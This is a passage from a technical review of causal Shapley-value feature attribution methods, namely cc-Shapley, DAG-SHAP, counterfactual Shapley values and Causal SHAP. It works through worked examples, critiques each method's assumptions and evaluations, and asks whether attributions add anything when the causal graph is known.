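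In another experiment, a model predicts the level of one protein, PKA, from measurements of seven others whose causal graph is known. By itself, a high level of the protein PKC is associated with slightly more PKA. The ordinary Shapley values for PKC are mixed or negative, while the cc-Shapley values keep the slight positive relationship. The graph contains colliders between the two proteins, so collider bias is a plausible explanation. However, this comparison shows only whether the values resemble the association between PKC alone and PKA, not whether they reflect what happens to PKA when someone changes PKC.

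The method needs the whole causal graph, with no hidden common causes, and usually an estimate of how each variable depends on its direct causes. It also fits two models for every feature in every context, which is practical only for a few features.

### Edges instead of features

A feature can influence the output both as an input to the model and through other features. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each arrow in the graph its own attribution. Its method, DAG-SHAP, can send a feature's actual value along one arrow while the feature's other arrows still carry typical values. The method must add an arrow into a feature before it adds the arrows out of that feature. A feature's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its outgoing arrows, and it describes the model's output. In the chain, this gives 2 and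 4, the same as the asymmetric values.

The two methods differ when inputs interact. Asymmetric values always add a cause before its effect, so the cause gets no share of what the two inputs produce only together. DAG-SHAP restricts when the arrow from cause to effect can be added, but the cause's direct arrow to the output can be added at any point. For the two coin flips with a zero-strength arrow, DAG-SHAP gives the flips 1/6 and 1/3, while asymmetric values give them 0 and 1/2. The DAG-SHAP values are closer to the original 1/4 each, but the zero-strength arrow still changes them.

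Sun and colleagues illustrate their method, DAG-SHAP, with X₁ and a noise term, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. X₂ is their sum, and the output is the larger of X₁ and X₂. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, they report causal Shapley values of 3/4 and 5/4, and DAG-SHAP values of 3/2 and 1/2. They argue that X₁ deserves the larger share because it also drives X₂. But their calculation starts from an output of 0, while later steps average over the noise. Elsewhere they define the baseline as the average output, which is 1. With that baseline, the causal Shapley values are 1/4 and 3/4, and the DAG-SHAP values are 1/2 each. DAG-SHAP still gives X₁ more credit than the causal Shapley values do, but no more than it gives X₂.

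In Sun and colleagues' experiments, DAG-SHAP comes closest to a reference answer on one synthetic and two real datasets, with two types of model. For a neural network on census data, its average error is 0.12, compared with 0.21 for causal Shapley values. To get the reference answer, they split some features into copies with one outgoing arrow each, apply asymmetric causal Shapley values and add up the copies. Because this reference uses the same principle as DAG-SHAP, the small errors show that the method is consistent, not that it predicts the effects of real interventions.

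### What would have happened in this case

Do-Shapley values average over all cases that could have the given feature values. The counterfactual Shapley values in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) instead explain the outcome of one actual case. They compare that outcome with what it would have been if some features had taken the values of a randomly chosen other case, with everything else about this case unchanged. The usual Shapley average over feature orders then divides the difference among the features.

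In the earlier example, the outcome equals a treatment multiplied by a trait, both +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose nobody has measured the trait. If a treated patient (+1) has the outcome +1, that patient's trait must be +1. With a randomly chosen treatment, this patient's average outcome would be 0, so the treatment gets a counterfactual value of 1. Its do-Shapley value is 0, because the treatment doesn't change the average outcome in the population.

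Counterfactual values require knowing much more than the causal graph. If the outcome is a coin flip that the treatment never affects, the patient's counterfactual value is 0. A different causal model, in which that value is not 0, can produce the same data, even in a randomised trial. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that data almost never determine the full causal model, so in one of their experiments they report bounds instead of single values.

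That experiment uses images of coloured digits in which the colour is correlated with the digit, but zeros are always white. One classifier sees the colours and the other sees greyscale images. Conditional values don't distinguish between the two classifiers. Do-Shapley values correctly give colour no credit in the greyscale classifier, but they give it credit when the other classifier sees a zero, even though changing the colour would not affect that classifier's output. For those images, the bounds on the counterfactual values include 0, which is consistent with colour having no effect but doesn't establish it.

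### Learning the graph from data

When the causal graph is unknown, an analyst can try to learn it. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link when a statistical test finds the two variables independent, either on their own or once other variables are known, and then determines the direction of as many remaining links as it can. A second algorithm estimates the strength of the effects. The method multiplies each feature's causal Shapley value by its share of the total effect strength, then rescales the results so that they sum to the right total.

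In the chain, an extra unit of X₁ raises the outcome by 1 and an extra unit of X₂ raises it by 2, so their shares are 1/3 and 2/3. The causal values of 1 and 5 become about 0.55 and 5.45, and 0.55 matches neither the direct nor the total effect of X₁. The new values also depend on the features' units. If someone records X₁ in units a tenth as large, its effect per unit falls to 0.1 and its attribution to about 0.06, unless the analyst standardises the features first.

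Ng and colleagues test the method on simulated data in which smoking and stress raise both coffee drinking and the risk of lung cancer. The algorithm recovers the causal graph, and coffee gets an attribution of zero, whereas a standard version of SHAP gives it 1.95. The method assigns zero to any feature with no path to the outcome in the graph, so a weak cause would also get zero if a test missed it and removed its link.

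The method also assumes there are no hidden common causes. In the subscription example, the algorithm would keep a link between discounts and renewal because the data don't include product need, and the discount could get credit for an association that product need created.

Data also don't always determine the direction of an arrow. In the earlier worlds X → M → Y and X ← M → Y, for example, the effect of X on Y is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Causal SHAP averages effects over the possible graphs, and an average of 0.5 would be wrong in both worlds. The algorithm that Martin and Haufe used for their random linear systems can determine such directions, but only if the effects are linear and the noise is not normally distributed. Ng and colleagues leave hidden variables and uncertainty about the graph to future work.

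Causal SHAP was evaluated with insertion tests on two medical datasets with no known causal graph. On the irritable bowel syndrome dataset, it scores 0.8594 and conditional Shapley values score 0.8589, but the scores vary by more than 0.02 between runs. Insertion tests also measure only the model's behavior.

### If the graph is known, why use an attribution?

The causal information in all these values comes from the graph, the data and any experiments, and the Shapley formula only divides it among the features. So the main objection is that anyone who knows the graph could estimate the effect of interest directly. In the chain, a direct estimate would show that setting X₁ to 2 raises the average output by 2, which is more useful than the causal Shapley value of 1 to someone deciding whether to make that change.

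Sun and colleagues reply that attributions have a different purpose. In their example, one person has a body mass index of 25 and sleeps 7 hours, and another has an index of 30 and sleeps 5 hours. On average, each extra unit of the index raises the risk of a heart attack by one percentage point, and each lost hour of sleep raises it by two. These effects add up to five points for weight and four for sleep, or nine in total, but the model's predicted risk is 11 points higher for the second person because the two factors reinforce each other. The average effects don't determine how to divide the 11 points between weight and sleep. Sun and colleagues suggest 6.5 points for weight and 4.5 for sleep as a possible division. If the average effects hold for this person, the Shapley formula gives 6 and 5.

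This reply is right that dividing a joint effect is a separate task, but the division is partly a convention. With the same graph, model and data, the chain gives either 1 and 5 or 2 and 4, and no experiment could show which is correct. Heskes and colleagues draw on psychological theories. Some hold that people judge causes by imagining many possible orders of events, which favours the first division, while others hold that people credit the root cause, which favours the second. They say user studies should test whether their values meet practitioners' needs.

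Estimating an attribution can also require more causal knowledge than estimating the effect someone wants to know. In the subscription simulation, sales calls are random, so comparing customers with more and fewer calls gives the total effect of calls without a causal graph. The do-Shapley value of sales calls also includes their effect when the discount is set by intervention, which the company can't estimate without data on product need.

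The objection is weakest when the model itself is under investigation. An auditor may want to know whether a lender's model responds to sex directly or through occupation and working hours. Splitting the attribution into direct and indirect parts would answer this, as long as the auditor's graph of how sex influences the other features is right. Estimating the effect of sex on actual loan repayment would not answer it.
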